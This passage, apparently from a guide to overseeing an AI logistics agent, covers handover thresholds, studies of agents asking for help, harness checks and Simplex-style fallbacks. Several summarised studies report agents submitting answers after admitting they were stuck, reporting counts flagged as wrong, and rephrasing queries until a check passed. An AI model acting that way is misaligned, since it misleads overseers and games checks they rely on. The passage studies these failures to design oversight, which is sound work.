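A wrong diagnosis can do more harm than the original problem. If the distributor treats a real jump in demand as a broken data feed, it discards the only warning of a shortage. If it treats triple-counted orders as real demand, it buys food that will spoil. It could also send a refrigerated truck to a thief if it mistakes a forged order for a sudden rise in demand.

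An alarm may also have more than one cause. When a port closes, the terminal's computers may go down too, breaking the data feed. A technician who restores the feed and clears the alarm would have fixed only the smaller problem, because the containers would still be stuck at the port.

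## Deciding when to hand over

A case that triggers an alarm may still not be worth a planner's time, because the agent may be right and the planner may be wrong or too late. The distributor can compare the expected cost of letting the agent proceed with that of handing the case over. Expected cost is the cost of a mistake multiplied by its probability, plus the cost of any review.

### The handover threshold

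Suppose a wrong reroute costs $2,000, and a planner who reviews a proposed reroute makes the wrong decision 1% of the time. Each review costs $50, made up of $10 for ten minutes of the planner's time and $40 for holding the container for an hour. (These figures are invented.) If the agent has a 10% chance of being wrong, letting it act costs $200 on average. Handing over costs an average of $70, which is the $50 review plus 1% of $2,000 for the planner's own mistakes, so it saves $130.

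In general, the distributor should hand over when

(agent's error probability − person's error probability) × loss > cost of review and delay

Dividing both sides by the loss gives a threshold for the agent's error probability, equal to the person's error probability plus the ratio of the review cost to the loss. For a reroute, the threshold is 1% + $50/$2,000, or 3.5%. It varies widely between actions, even with the same planner and the same $50 review.

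| Action | Loss from a mistake | Hand over if the agent's chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|
| Book the usual carrier | $150 | 34.3% |
| Switch to another approved carrier | $400 | 13.5% |
| Reroute one container | $2,000 | 3.5% |
| Cancel a truck with no replacement booked | $40,000 | 1.1% |

For the truck, the threshold is barely above the planner's error rate, so the agent would have to be almost as reliable as the planner to act alone. This supports the "ask first" level set for this action in the operating limits.

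The threshold for handing over rises when containers have to wait for a planner. When the port closes, 120 reroutes reach the two planners at once. At ten minutes each, the reroutes take the planners ten hours of uninterrupted work, and the average container waits about five hours. This raises the average cost of delay from $40 to $200 per container and the threshold to 11.5%. For the last container in the queue, the threshold is 21.5%.

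The agent probably also makes more errors on such a day, so a higher threshold doesn't necessarily mean fewer handovers. But it gives the planners a reason to start with the containers where they can prevent the largest loss, instead of taking them in order of arrival.

### What a poor estimate costs

The rule requires the agent's error probability for the case at hand, and an average is a poor substitute. If 90 of 100 reroutes are easy, with a 1% chance of error each, and 10 are hard, with a 41% chance each, the average is 5%.

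If the agent estimates a 2% chance of error for every reroute, the rule lets it do all 100, at an expected cost of $10,000. If it gives the correct average of 5% for every reroute, its estimates are perfectly calibrated, but the planners review all 100, and the cost is $7,000. If it can tell the hard cases from the easy ones, the planners review only 10, without needing to see the other 90, and the cost falls to $2,500.

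The distributor can base its estimates on past reroutes that planners have checked, grouped by features such as the port, the carrier and the number of systems that agreed on the container's position. It would need about 85 correct reroutes in a row within a group to be reasonably sure that the error rate is below 3.5%. For a port closure, it may have no such records, so it has to assume a high error rate and hand over by default until it has some.

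### Whether to wait for more evidence

Besides handing over now or finishing alone, the agent can make one more check and then decide. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent has chosen the wrong route, and a $2 query to the terminal will show whether it has. If the agent makes the query and hands over only when the route is wrong, the expected cost is $9, compared with $70 for handing over at once.

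Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem, because the aim is to find the best moment to stop gathering evidence and act. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, applied optimal stopping to a small language model that can pass a task to a stronger one partway through. After each step, the system estimates the small model's chance of eventual success from signals such as how certain the model was of its latest word. Because a model can be certain and wrong, the system learns from past runs how those signals relate to success.

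At the last step, the small model should hand over if its chance of success is no higher than the stronger model's success rate minus the ratio of the handover cost to the loss. With the distributor's figures, this threshold is 99% − 2.5% = 96.5%, which corresponds to the same 3.5% chance of error as before. Thresholds at earlier steps can be higher because handing over early saves the cost of the remaining steps, or lower because the model may learn something useful by waiting.

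In Shaikh's simulation, the small model was right 60% of the time and the stronger one 90%, and each further step cost little. During the first 39 steps, the best policy handed over only if the chance of success fell to a threshold of between 2% and 8%. At the last step, the threshold was 75%. This policy handed over 40% of tasks, and 96.0% of final answers were right. A simpler rule that ignored the value of further evidence handed over 68% of tasks, cost more and got 93.4% of answers right.

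Shaikh also proved a limit on the cost of poor estimates. If the threshold is set where finishing alone and handing over cost the same, the extra cost per decision is at most the loss multiplied by the average error in the estimated probability. An average error of two percentage points would therefore cost the distributor at most $40 a reroute.

The worst errors come from failures that look like successes. When Shaikh gave 30% of the failing tasks the signals of successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the system also asked for help less often. Shaikh concludes that better calibration matters more than a cleverer decision rule. The proof alone does not establish this, because it gives only an upper limit, and the simulation shows that a crude rule also does harm. But no threshold can catch a failure that looks safe. Shaikh also warns that a low calibration error is not enough,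 for the same reason that the 5% estimate was not enough for the distributor.

There is little evidence from real models. Shaikh, an independent researcher, tested one pair of models on 257 programming tasks, but used a single fixed threshold and so did not test the optimal-stopping schedule. Handing over partway through reached 75% accuracy with 30% less computation than waiting for a complete answer. The stronger model solved 80.9% of all tasks but only 54 of the 97 that the small model failed, because hard tasks tend to be hard for both.

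The same may be true of planners. If they make mistakes in 1% of ordinary reroutes but 10% of the difficult ones the agent hands them, the threshold for a reroute rises from 3.5% to 12.5%.

Shaikh gives every handover the same penalty, which is reasonable when the recipient is a model that can take many requests at once. But two human planners work through a queue, so each new handover delays the others, and at night nobody may answer. Shaikh's small model can also continue without doing harm while it waits for more evidence, because it only produces text. The distributor's agent can do so only until it cancels the original truck.

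### Whether agents ask when they should

An agent could make these calculations well and still not ask for help. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested this with 300 software and database tasks. They took tasks that strong models could already solve and removed or obscured some of the information. The 1,131 resulting gaps were missing facts, ambiguous requests or contradictory instructions. One task asked for the number of "quick pit stops" in motor races without defining "quick".

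The agents could question a language model that simulated a person and had a list of the missing facts. It answered only questions that addressed one of those gaps. The four models tested were GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With full information, they solved 75–89% of tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide whether to ask, they solved 4–24%. The best result was 39.3% on database tasks and 9.4% on software tasks.

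The models failed in different ways. The two GPT models rarely asked questions. Gemini asked more on the database tasks, but only 36% of its questions there addressed a real gap. Claude often wrote that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway, much as the agents in the *STOCKTAKE* simulation diagnosed a supply problem and then ordered badly.

Many gaps became apparent only during the work. On the database tasks, Claude found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. A distributor therefore can't rely on an agent to ask all its questions before it starts a reroute, and the agent needs a way to ask at every step.

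Training can help models ask better questions. The researchers trained Qwen3 32B, a smaller model, on 120 tasks, rewarding each useful question and penalizing each irrelevant one. When given new tasks, it asked better questions and solved more of the tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests it learned something more general than when to query a particular table.

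The size of the drop depends on the benchmark's design. The benchmark includes only tasks that models almost never solved without asking, so every task required a question. The simulated person also answered at once, and asking carried no penalty, so under the handover rule it was nearly always worth asking. The benchmark shows that agents miss gaps, but not whether they would leave two busy planners alone when the agents need no help.

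*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks in simulated environments. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. In the other, a single change means that it should refuse or ask, for instance because two records now disagree. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

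The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, models got 80.6% of tasks right when they should have acted and 59.1% when they should not have. They did worst on conflicting evidence, passing 28% of pairs on average, compared with 67% when they lacked a necessary tool. This weakness is a problem for a distributor because a port closure is likely to produce conflicting records.

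When the reason to stop appeared during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool had already returned it to the agent. Seven models cancelled a flight before they noticed that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. The models were also not noticeably more careful when an action would change something. They correctly held back in 58.5% of those tasks, compared with 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information.

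Liu and colleagues ran each task only once per model. Language models generated the tasks and helped to score them, although human reviewers judged 94–98% of a sample to be well designed. Half the tasks called for restraint, a far higher share than on an ordinary day at the distributor. The score gives every mistake the same weight, so an unnecessary question counts as much as a cancelled truck. An agent with a lower score could be cheaper to run if its mistakes were mostly unnecessary questions.

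### The model, a second model or the harness

In both benchmarks, the agent's own model decided when to hand over. The distributor could instead give that decision to a second model that reviews the first, or to the harness. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) compared all three.

An API, the interface through which programs request data from each other, may ignore part of a request and still report success. For example, a planner might ask how many of the 120 stranded containers hold dairy products, and a tracking system that does not recognise the product filter would return 120. Researchers found silent failures of this general kind in 11 of 15 public research APIs. In the worst case, the count was 691 times too large.

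The answer looks normal, so the harness also asks for the number of containers without dairy products and for the total. If 70 containers hold dairy products and 50 do not, the total should be 120. If the system ignores the filter, all three requests return 120. The first two counts then add up to 240 instead of 120, so at least one count must be wrong.

In the main experiment, seven open models answered counting questions about a catalogue of 400 records while the researchers introduced faults of this kind. Every setup with a second model used the same one.

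| Arrangement | Wrong answers with a fault | Correct answers without a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Agent decides, no check | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| Agent decides after a warning | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| Agent decides after a warning and may answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 83.5% |
| Second model sees the check's results and advises the agent | 71.2% | 86.5% |
| Second model does not see the results, harness blocks what it rejects | 70.8% | 83.7% |
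| Second model sees the results, harness blocks what it rejects | 6.1% | 81.7% |
| Harness withholds any count that fails the check | 1.7% | 84.9% |

A second model helped little without the extra requests, because it had no more evidence than the first. Given the results of those requests, it flagged 82.4% of the runs with a fault, but the agent still reported the flagged count in 77.4% of flagged runs. The agents took some account of the warnings, since their average stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned it.

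Permission to give no number made a large difference, but only when combined with evidence. With an instruction to be cautious but no check, 73.3% of answers were wrong. With both evidence and permission, the share of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59%, depending on the model. When the harness withheld the count, no model gave more than 3.7% wrong answers.

Stronger models still needed the harness. Without protection, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a wrong count in 89.4% of runs with a fault, more than the average open model. A warning alone cut this to 11.3%, but two other models in the same family, Terra and Luna, were still wrong in 53.9% and 63.2% of runs. With the harness in control, none of the three was wrong in more than 1.4%. Company policy prevented the researchers from releasing the logs, so outsiders cannot check these runs.

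How the harness handles a failed value also matters. One version accepted only checked counts but left the failed count visible to the agent. Some agents then kept asking in different ways until another count passed, and up to 24.8% of a model's answers were wrong. Another version tried to repair the failed count. On new kinds of fault, 49 of its 216 answers were wrong repairs that it had marked as verified. A planner who receives a number marked "verified" has little reason to check it, so a handover is safer than an automatic repair that nobody has tested on that fault.

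The harness avoids wrong answers mostly by declining to answer. In runs with a fault, 95.8% of its answers were "cannot be determined", and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. For the distributor, each "cannot be determined" is a handover to its planners. The researchers calculated that if a quarter of requests had a fault, the protected agent would answer 67% of questions, with 3.3% of those answers wrong. Without protection, it would answer 90%, with 24.6% of those answers wrong. For every 100 questions, protection would send about 23 more to the planners and prevent about 20 wrong answers. If a review costs $50 and a mistake costs $2,000, the distributor would spend about $1,150 on reviews to avoid about $40,000 in mistakes.

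The results were weaker outside the main experiment. On six new kinds of fault, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, because some faults keep the sums consistent. In a test on simulated retail orders, they fell from 78.6% to 11.0%. On nine real APIs with an error in their documentation, they fell from 89.8% to 21.3%, but rejecting any request that used an unlisted filter name worked just as well. The distributor should probably add that check first.

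The study concerns counts, where a sum can prove that something is wrong. Many freight decisions have no such test. For example, no calculation will show that "Thursday" is the wrong sailing date. When a check can be mistaken, Dip and colleagues let the harness issue a warning but not withhold the output. The distributor could send cases that fail such a check to a planner if the likely loss justifies the review.

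Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, recommends a similar division for agents in general. If data are missing or evidence conflicts, a supervisor separate from the planning model takes no action and passes the case to a person, with a short explanation. This design advice is not based on an experiment, but Dip and colleagues' results support separating the supervisor from the planning model.

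### Problems no rule foresees

A harness can enforce only the checks that somebody wrote. Suppose the terminal emails its customers that dock workers will vote on a strike at six o'clock, and one of the distributor's containers is due at eight. The port is open, every record is recent and no limit has been exceeded, but a language model can infer from the email that the container may get stuck.

*Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) argues for model judgement on the grounds that an agent that understands a rule's purpose can apply it to situations the rule's author never considered, as a good employee would. The paper's system puts the rules and the reasons for them in the agent's instructions. Before each important action, the agent has to write down which rules apply, then proceed, correct its plan or ask a person.

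The agent was tested on software that manages orders for supermarkets, in four scenarios run ten times each. It made the right decision in 38 of 40 runs, and all 19 of its requests for human review were justified. But in one of the ten runs with a $45,000 order, it made the wrong decision, although the rules required approval above $10,000. A harness that compared the order's value with that limit would have stopped the order every time. With only ten runs, the agent's true success rate on such orders could be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%.

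The test also gives little support to the argument about unforeseen situations. Bandara and colleagues point to a scenario in which someone tried to trick the agent into contacting an unknown supplier, and the agent usually chose a verified one instead. But they had already given the agent a rule to contact only verified suppliers. They did not compare their system with rules enforced from outside, and they recommend adding such rules where a company needs the same decision every time.

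The main argument for model judgement is therefore that written rules miss some cases, as the strike email shows. The distributor can use both rules and judgement if it lets the agent add handovers but not remove them. The harness stops any action that exceeds a limit or fails a reliable check, whatever the agent writes. The agent can also ask for a planner at any step, even for a reason that no rule mentions.

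This will produce some false alarms, and the planners can record which requests were worth their time. If several useful requests are about strike votes, the distributor can add a rule that holds bookings through a port from the announcement of a vote until its result, so that it no longer depends on the agent noticing the next email.

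## Choosing what the system does in the meantime

After a handover, a container may wait hours for a planner while the distributor's other orders and bookings still have to go out. The distributor should decide in advance which reduced mode each kind of work will enter. Otherwise the agent either carries on as before or stops, and both can be unsafe.

### Six reduced modes

The table starts with the mode that leaves the agent the most freedom.

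| Mode | What still happens | When it is right | How it does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter caps | The agent acts alone within smaller limits, such as one reroute a day instead of five | The alarm may be false, or mistakes cost more than usual | The agent makes the same mistakes in smaller amounts, and urgent orders wait |
| Proposals only | The agent drafts actions, and the harness holds them for approval | The data are sound, the decision is unusual and a planner is free | Drafts pile up, and tired planners approve them unread |
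| Last approved plan | The harness repeats the last plan a planner approved, such as last week's orders | A feed has broken but conditions have probably not changed | The plan gets more out of date every day |
| Simple rule | A formula places the orders | The model is unreliable but the stock figures and lead times are sound | The formula ignores everything except its few inputs |
| Hold | The harness blocks new commitments of one kind, and existing ones continue | Waiting is cheap and an answer should come soon | Bookings lapse, and shortages appear days later |
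| Safe stop | The harness secures all open work and then shuts the agent down | An attacker may control the agent, or no other mode is safe | All the work falls on the planners at once |

The right fallback mode depends on what has failed. If the stock feed shows 700 cases when the warehouse holds 500, the simple rule will order 200 cases too few, just as the agent would, because both use the same feed. Repeating last week's orders is safer for a day or two. But if a port closes, repeating last week's plan would keep sending containers there, even with every feed working.

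Each mode also needs a time limit. A missed day of yoghurt orders causes a shortage nine days later, so the harness could end any hold by mid-afternoon and place whatever order the simple rule gives.

If the system only proposes actions, two planners can't properly review all 400 daily decisions, so this option is less cautious than it looks. A program can reject some of the faulty proposals before the planners see them. In *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that advise industrial plants, a separate evaluator decides whether each proposed action is eligible and, if it isn't, explains the first check the action failed. The benchmark only evaluates advice, so it doesn't show how well such a filter would protect a working operation.

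An agent that chooses its own fallback may turn to people when they are busiest. Bai, Ding and Taylor (2026), in *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough*, gave two models simulated healthcare tasks, such as registering patients, with problems that included technical faults, staffing and queues and grew worse in three stages. In the first stage, 10 of the 120 written plans involved human support. In the last, all 120 did, and 88 left the core of the task to a person. Nobody carried out these plans, and asking for help may often have been right. But a port closure would also keep both planners busy, so the distributor needs some fallback modes that run without them.

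### A simple controller behind a complex one

Control engineers have long used simple rules to back up complicated software. In the Simplex architecture, a simple, trusted controller takes over from a complex one that nobody can fully verify.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with two programs that sort a list, a slow one that engineers have proved correct and a fast one that they cannot prove correct. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, and then check that the result is in order. If the result is out of order or late, the slow program sorts the list, so the final answer is always right even if the fast program has faults.

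An aircraft needs a different check, because it may be impossible to tell whether a steering command is correct. Simplex checks whether the simple controller could still keep the aircraft stable after the command. If it might not, the system rejects the command. Otherwise, it accepts the complex controller's command without confirming that it is correct. Sha's real example is the Boeing 777, whose normal controller is new and complex. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle.

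The timing of the switch is therefore critical. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) put neural networks in control of a balancing pendulum and a small rover, each with a simple backup. For the pendulum, they estimated the positions from which the backup could still recover, and made the monitor switch to it before the pendulum left that region. The backup prevented faults in their experiments. They also ran it in an isolated part of the computer, so that a fault in the neural network or an attack on it could not reach the backup. The distributor should likewise keep its ordering formula where the agent cannot change the target.

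The backup can be much less capable than the system it replaces. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that a backup only has to maintain or restore safety within a defined range. For example, a formula can keep yoghurt in stock without reading emails or negotiating with carriers.

It is less clear how far Simplex can protect a logistics agent. Engineers have equations for a pendulum but none for whether a new route makes sense. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls adapting such methods to language models an open question. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) puts a similar gate in front of changes that agents propose to cloud computing systems. The gate enforces the approval procedure, but the judgement that a change is sensible is still probabilistic. The distributor can get firm protection for quantities,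 such as the amount of stock on order, but weaker protection for judgements, such as which supermarket can wait.

### What a safe stop has to protect

Developers of driverless vehicles use the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the vehicle cannot or should not finish its trip. A vehicle might reach it by pulling onto the shoulder and switching on its hazard lights.

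Suppose a driverless truck is carrying the distributor's yoghurt when mud covers a sensor. The truck pulls over and waits for a technician. Other drivers are now safer, but the yoghurt still needs refrigeration. If the refrigeration unit has fuel for ten hours and the technician arrives in four, the yoghurt stays cold. If the truck stops on Friday night and nobody comes until Monday, the fuel runs out and the yoghurt spoils.

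A safe stop for the logistics agent has the same weakness, so the distributor has to define the stop for each shipment. Before the agent shuts down, every container should be somewhere with power, and one named person should be responsible for it and know how long the container can stay there.

### The base-stock rule and its range

The base-stock rule is the most obvious simple rule for the distributor's orders. Each morning, a program adds the stock in the warehouse to the stock on order and subtracts anything the distributor still owes customers. It then orders enough to bring the total up to a fixed target.

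The target has to cover the lead time plus the time between reviews. With a nine-day lead time and a daily review, that is ten days, because an order not placed today can go out tomorrow at the earliest. Average demand over ten days is 1,000 cases, with a standard deviation of 20 × √10, or about 63. To cover demand in 95% of ten-day periods, the distributor adds 1.645 standard deviations, or 104 cases, which gives a target of 1,104.

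With a fixed target, the rule orders what the distributor sold the day before. This makes it predictable, but it works only while the lead time stays close to nine days.

| Lead time | Average demand to cover | Chance that 1,104 cases are enough | Target for 95% cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 days | 1,000 | 95% | 1,104 |
| 10 days | 1,100 | 52% | 1,209 |
| 12 days | 1,300 | 0.3% | 1,419 |
| 20 days | 2,100 | Practically none | 2,251 |

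One extra day cuts the cover from 95% to about 52%. The operating limits let the agent act alone when lead times are as long as 12 days, so the fallback has a narrower range than the agent it replaces.

If the port closure stretches the lead time to 20 days, average demand over the period is 2,100 cases, nearly twice the target. If the delay lasted and supermarkets did not accept late deliveries, they would eventually receive only about 53 cases a day under the rule (1,104 ÷ 21), roughly half of what they want.

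Entering the new lead time solves only part of the problem. The target rises to 2,251, and the rule immediately orders 1,147 cases on top of the usual 100. None of them will arrive for 20 days. On an ordinary morning, the warehouse has only about 200 cases, because the other 900 are on their way. If those are stuck too, the distributor runs out in two days. If the port reopens after three days, the distributor has ordered more than eleven days of surplus chilled food.

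The base-stock rule therefore needs its own operating limits. When the lead time goes outside them, the harness should stop using the rule for the affected products and ask a planner, who can look for another supplier or share out the remaining stock.

The distributor can also use the rule on ordinary days, in a version of Simplex. The agent may place any order that keeps the stock on hand and on order between, say, 1,000 and 1,500 cases. If an order would take the total outside that range, the harness replaces it with the rule's order. Below 1,000 cases, the rule might not be able to prevent a shortage. The upper limit depends on how long the food keeps.

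Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between controllers can make a system unstable. If the agent aims for 1,400 cases and the rule for 1,104, each switch to the rule stops orders for about three days, and each switch back adds an order of about 400 cases. Frequent switching would make orders to the supplier swing wildly even though customers were buying the same amount every day.

### How agents ordered in the Beer Game

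The more erratically an agent orders, the more reason the distributor has to prefer a rule. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) measured this variability with the Beer Game, a classroom simulation from the 1960s.

In the game, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory form a chain. Each week, every player decides how much beer to order from the next one up. Orders take a week to arrive and shipments take two. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week and an unfilled order for a case costs $1. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players cannot talk to one another.

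People tend to forget the beer they have already ordered and order more when it hasn't arrived. A small rise in customer demand then causes larger swings in orders further up the supply chain, which economists call the bullwhip effect.

The researchers gave each role to a language model and played the same 25-week game 30 times per set-up. They changed nothing between runs, but the costs varied greatly. The last column shows the standard deviation as a share of the average.

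| Set-up | Average cost | Worst cost in 30 runs | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a budget cap | About $1,240 | About $1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen-3 4B after further training | $952 | $1,353 | 13% |

Long and colleagues use the term agent bullwhip for the growth of these differences between identical games. The retailer's orders barely varied from run to run, but the factory's varied widely, and the differences grew as the weeks passed. They persisted even when customers bought exactly four cases every week, so changing demand was not the cause.

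A simplified mathematical model shows how this happens. Each step up the chain multiplies the variance of orders by at least

1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ)

where θ is the number of weeks of demand that the stock target covers and λ is the weight that the forecast gives to the newest order. If θ is 3 and λ is 0.3, the factor is about 3.8. Random variation with a standard deviation of one case in the retailer's target then becomes a standard deviation of at least ten cases in the factory's orders. If λ is zero, the forecast never changes and the factor is 1. This is a good reason to keep the target fixed in a fallback rule, as long as conditions stay within its range.

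Voting did not help. Long and colleagues asked the model for each order 10 times, and then 100 times, and used the most common answer, but the runs still differed substantially and some orders were still extreme. They conclude that the model had no stable ordering policy, so repeated answers often contained the same mistakes, such as overreacting to unfilled orders.

Budget caps worked better. In 20-week games, a cap cut average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, but only 3% for Qwen. In the longer game, it cut Qwen's average cost by 22% and its worst cost by 45%. This is good evidence for tighter caps as a reduced mode, but the researchers set the cap in the longer game at twice the total customer demand, which a company would not know in advance during a disruption. They acknowledge that a cap can be too loose to give much protection or so tight that it blocks a necessary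 response.

Further training produced the largest improvement. The model played many simulated games, and the training reinforced decisions that led to lower costs than in comparable games. This worked when one shared model learned from all four roles, but results were worse than with no training when each role had its own model that learned only from that role's costs. A distributor rarely sees its suppliers' and customers' costs, so it may not be able to train a shared model this way.

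The comparison with people is less impressive than it appears. The paper claims savings of up to 80% against teams of Georgia Tech students. The text attributes these savings to Qwen-3 4B, but the results table lists the same figures under Qwen2.5 3B. For the 25-week game, the paper gives the students' average cost as $6,739, whereas the six results it lists average $6,239. Two disastrous games account for much of that average. The median team spent about $3,500, less than the average for GPT-5 mini or Llama 4 Maverick.

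The test conditions were also fairly familiar. Customers bought four cases a week for four weeks and eight a week from then on, which is the standard pattern in a famous game that was probably described in the models' pretraining data. No supplier failed, no route closed and the lead times never changed. The jump in demand was somewhat newer to the trained model, which had been trained on random demand, mostly at higher levels, and never on a sudden step. The study therefore shows that agents can be erratic in fairly ordinary conditions, and that caps and training make them steadier, but it provides no evidence about a port closure. It also did not compare the agents with a base-stock rule, so it cannot show which would have cost less.

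### When a rule does better

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) did make that comparison. Each agent ran 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days, with one shared warehouse, 1,372 possible products and a starting balance of 40,000 yuan. New stock took about three days to arrive, and every visit to a machine cost 35 yuan. The simulation based customer demand on a real vending company's sales records.

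The competing program ordered enough each week to bring stock up to a target level. It was more sophisticated than the distributor's formula because it updated the target using the last 30 days of sales and tried different prices.

| Operator | Average final assets (thousand yuan) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 |
| Rule-based program | 211 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 |
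| Kimi K3 | 92 |

Four of the five agents did worse than the program in all three of their runs, while GPT-6.1 Sol beat it in all three. Switching to a rule can therefore improve results for a weaker model even on an ordinary day, but it makes them worse for the strongest model. The distributor would accept that loss only when it has reason to distrust the agent.

A stock formula would have avoided some of the failures. Kimi K3 ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times, although some of the products were not selling. By the last order, the warehouse held 2,158 units of one unsold product, and the agent bought 80 more. Under a rule that counts existing stock, it would have bought none. GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send out more of a product than the warehouse held, corrected the mistake, and then repeated it five days later.

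All the runs used one simulated world, with changing weather and holidays but no major disruptions. A base-stock rule also beat some of the models in the *STOCKTAKE* simulation, which did include major disruptions.

*The Collaboration Paradox* (Dhar, 2026) tested disruptions directly and got much worse results from a fixed rule. A simulated supplier, manufacturer and retailer traded one product for 150 days. On day 60, one of four disruptions occurred: production time doubled for 20 days, deliveries slowed for 15 days, demand rose by half for 20 days, or the manufacturer lost 70% of its stock.

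The fixed rule met only 11–12% of customer demand in all four scenarios. An AI agent that looked after only the manufacturer did about the same, except after the loss of stock, when a large emergency order raised the share to 17%.

These results are weak evidence about well-designed rules. Every disruption began on day 60, so a rule that had worked until then would have met more than a third of total demand even if it had delivered nothing afterwards. This rule met only 11%, so it must have been failing long before the disruptions, probably because its target was far too low. The distributor's 1,104-case target would fail in a similar way if somebody had entered the wrong lead time.

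Dhar's main finding concerns a team of agents that shared information and performed even worse, often meeting less than 5% of demand. The manufacturer's agent ordered on behalf of the whole chain, but the program had no step for sending the goods on, so the manufacturer's warehouse filled up while the retailer, which no longer placed its own orders, ran out. Dhar attributes this hoarding to flawed operating logic, not to the AI's strategy. After he corrected the logic, the system met all demand during a transport disruption under each of three strategies. But that experiment used ordinary code in place of the language model's output, so it does not show that a live model would have done as well.

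A change of mode can create the same gap at the distributor. If the base-stock rule takes over the yoghurt orders but doesn't book a truck with each one, as the agent did, the yoghurt will sit at the supplier. For every task the agent stops doing, the distributor has to name the program or person that takes it on.

Amazon almost never uses fallbacks, according to *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* (2019), a company article about large computer systems. The main danger is that a system rarely enters its backup mode, so faults there go unnoticed until an emergency. In 2001, a fast data store behind Amazon's retail website failed, and the site fell back to querying the main database. The extra load turned a partial failure into an outage of the whole site and disrupted order fulfilment.

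A logistics company can't follow Amazon's example completely, because food still has to arrive when the agent stops. But it can avoid a backup that runs only in emergencies. If the harness calculates the base-stock order every day and compares it with the agent's, planners can spot a wrong lead time or a missing product before they have to rely on the rule.

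## Stopping partway through a sequence of actions

A switch to a reduced mode can interrupt the agent halfway through a reroute. Suppose it has cancelled the original truck and changed the customs papers to name a new port, but has not yet booked a truck there. The container now has no transport, and customs may hold it if it lands at a port the papers do not name. The distributor would be better off if the agent had finished the reroute, or had never started and left it with a truck and papers that matched the container's route. At 99% success per step, about one reroute in nine runs into an error, so the distributor has to plan for half-finished work.

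### Sagas and compensating actions

Database engineers faced a similar problem in the 1980s with tasks that ran for hours or days. A database usually treats a task as one transaction, in which either all the changes take effect or none do. To guarantee this, it typically locks the records involved until the task ends, and other users wait. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting a long task into short transactions that each release their records as soon as they finish. They called the whole sequence a saga. Each step T has a compensating action C that offsets it, and the system guarantees that one of two sequences will run:

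T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

In the second sequence, the saga stops after step j and the system offsets the finished steps in reverse order.

A compensating action does not necessarily restore the earlier state. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's example, a program that cancels an airline seat subtracts one from the number of reservations rather than restoring the old number, because other customers may have booked in the meantime. Similarly, if the distributor's agent withdraws an order for 500 cases, it must leave any orders placed since then unchanged.

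The system can also complete the sequence by returning to a save-point, a stored record of the task's progress, and running the remaining steps. This can avoid compensating actions, but only if every remaining step will succeed after enough attempts.

A reroute needs both methods. In the *saga pattern*, as described in arc42's online reference for software architects, the steps that have compensating actions come first. The pivot comes next. After it the saga must go forward, so every later step must be one that the system can repeat until it succeeds.

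For the distributor, the pivot is telling the shipping line to unload at the new port. Until then, the agent can abandon the reroute for a small fee. Once the line has confirmed, the container will arrive at the new port, so finishing the reroute is safer than trying to go back.

### Twelve steps in two orders

The table lists the 12 steps of the invented reroute. The cancel-first order cancels the old plan before building the new one, as a person might when sure that the new plan will work. The reserve-first order starts with checks and reservations and leaves most of the irreversible steps until the end.

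| Action | Type | How to undo it | Place in cancel-first order | Place in reserve-first order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the container's position and the closure | Reversible | Nothing to undo | 1 | 1 |
| Check that the new port is open and approved | Reversible | Nothing to undo | 6 | 2 |
| Get the shipping line's price for unloading there | Reversible | Nothing to undo | 8 | 3 |
| Reserve refrigerated space at the new port | Reversible | Release it free within 24 hours | 7 | 4 |
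| Reserve a new warehouse slot | Reversible | Release it | 10 | 5 |
| Book a truck from the new port | Compensable | Cancel for $150 | 9 | 6 |
| Change the port on the customs papers | Compensable | Change it back for $60 | 4 | 7 |
| Tell the shipping line to unload at the new port | Irreversible | No way back once the line confirms | 11 | 8 |
| Cancel the original truck | Irreversible | No way back once the truck takes other work | 2 | 9 |
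| Release the old warehouse slot | Compensable | Rebook, perhaps for a later day | 3 | 10 |
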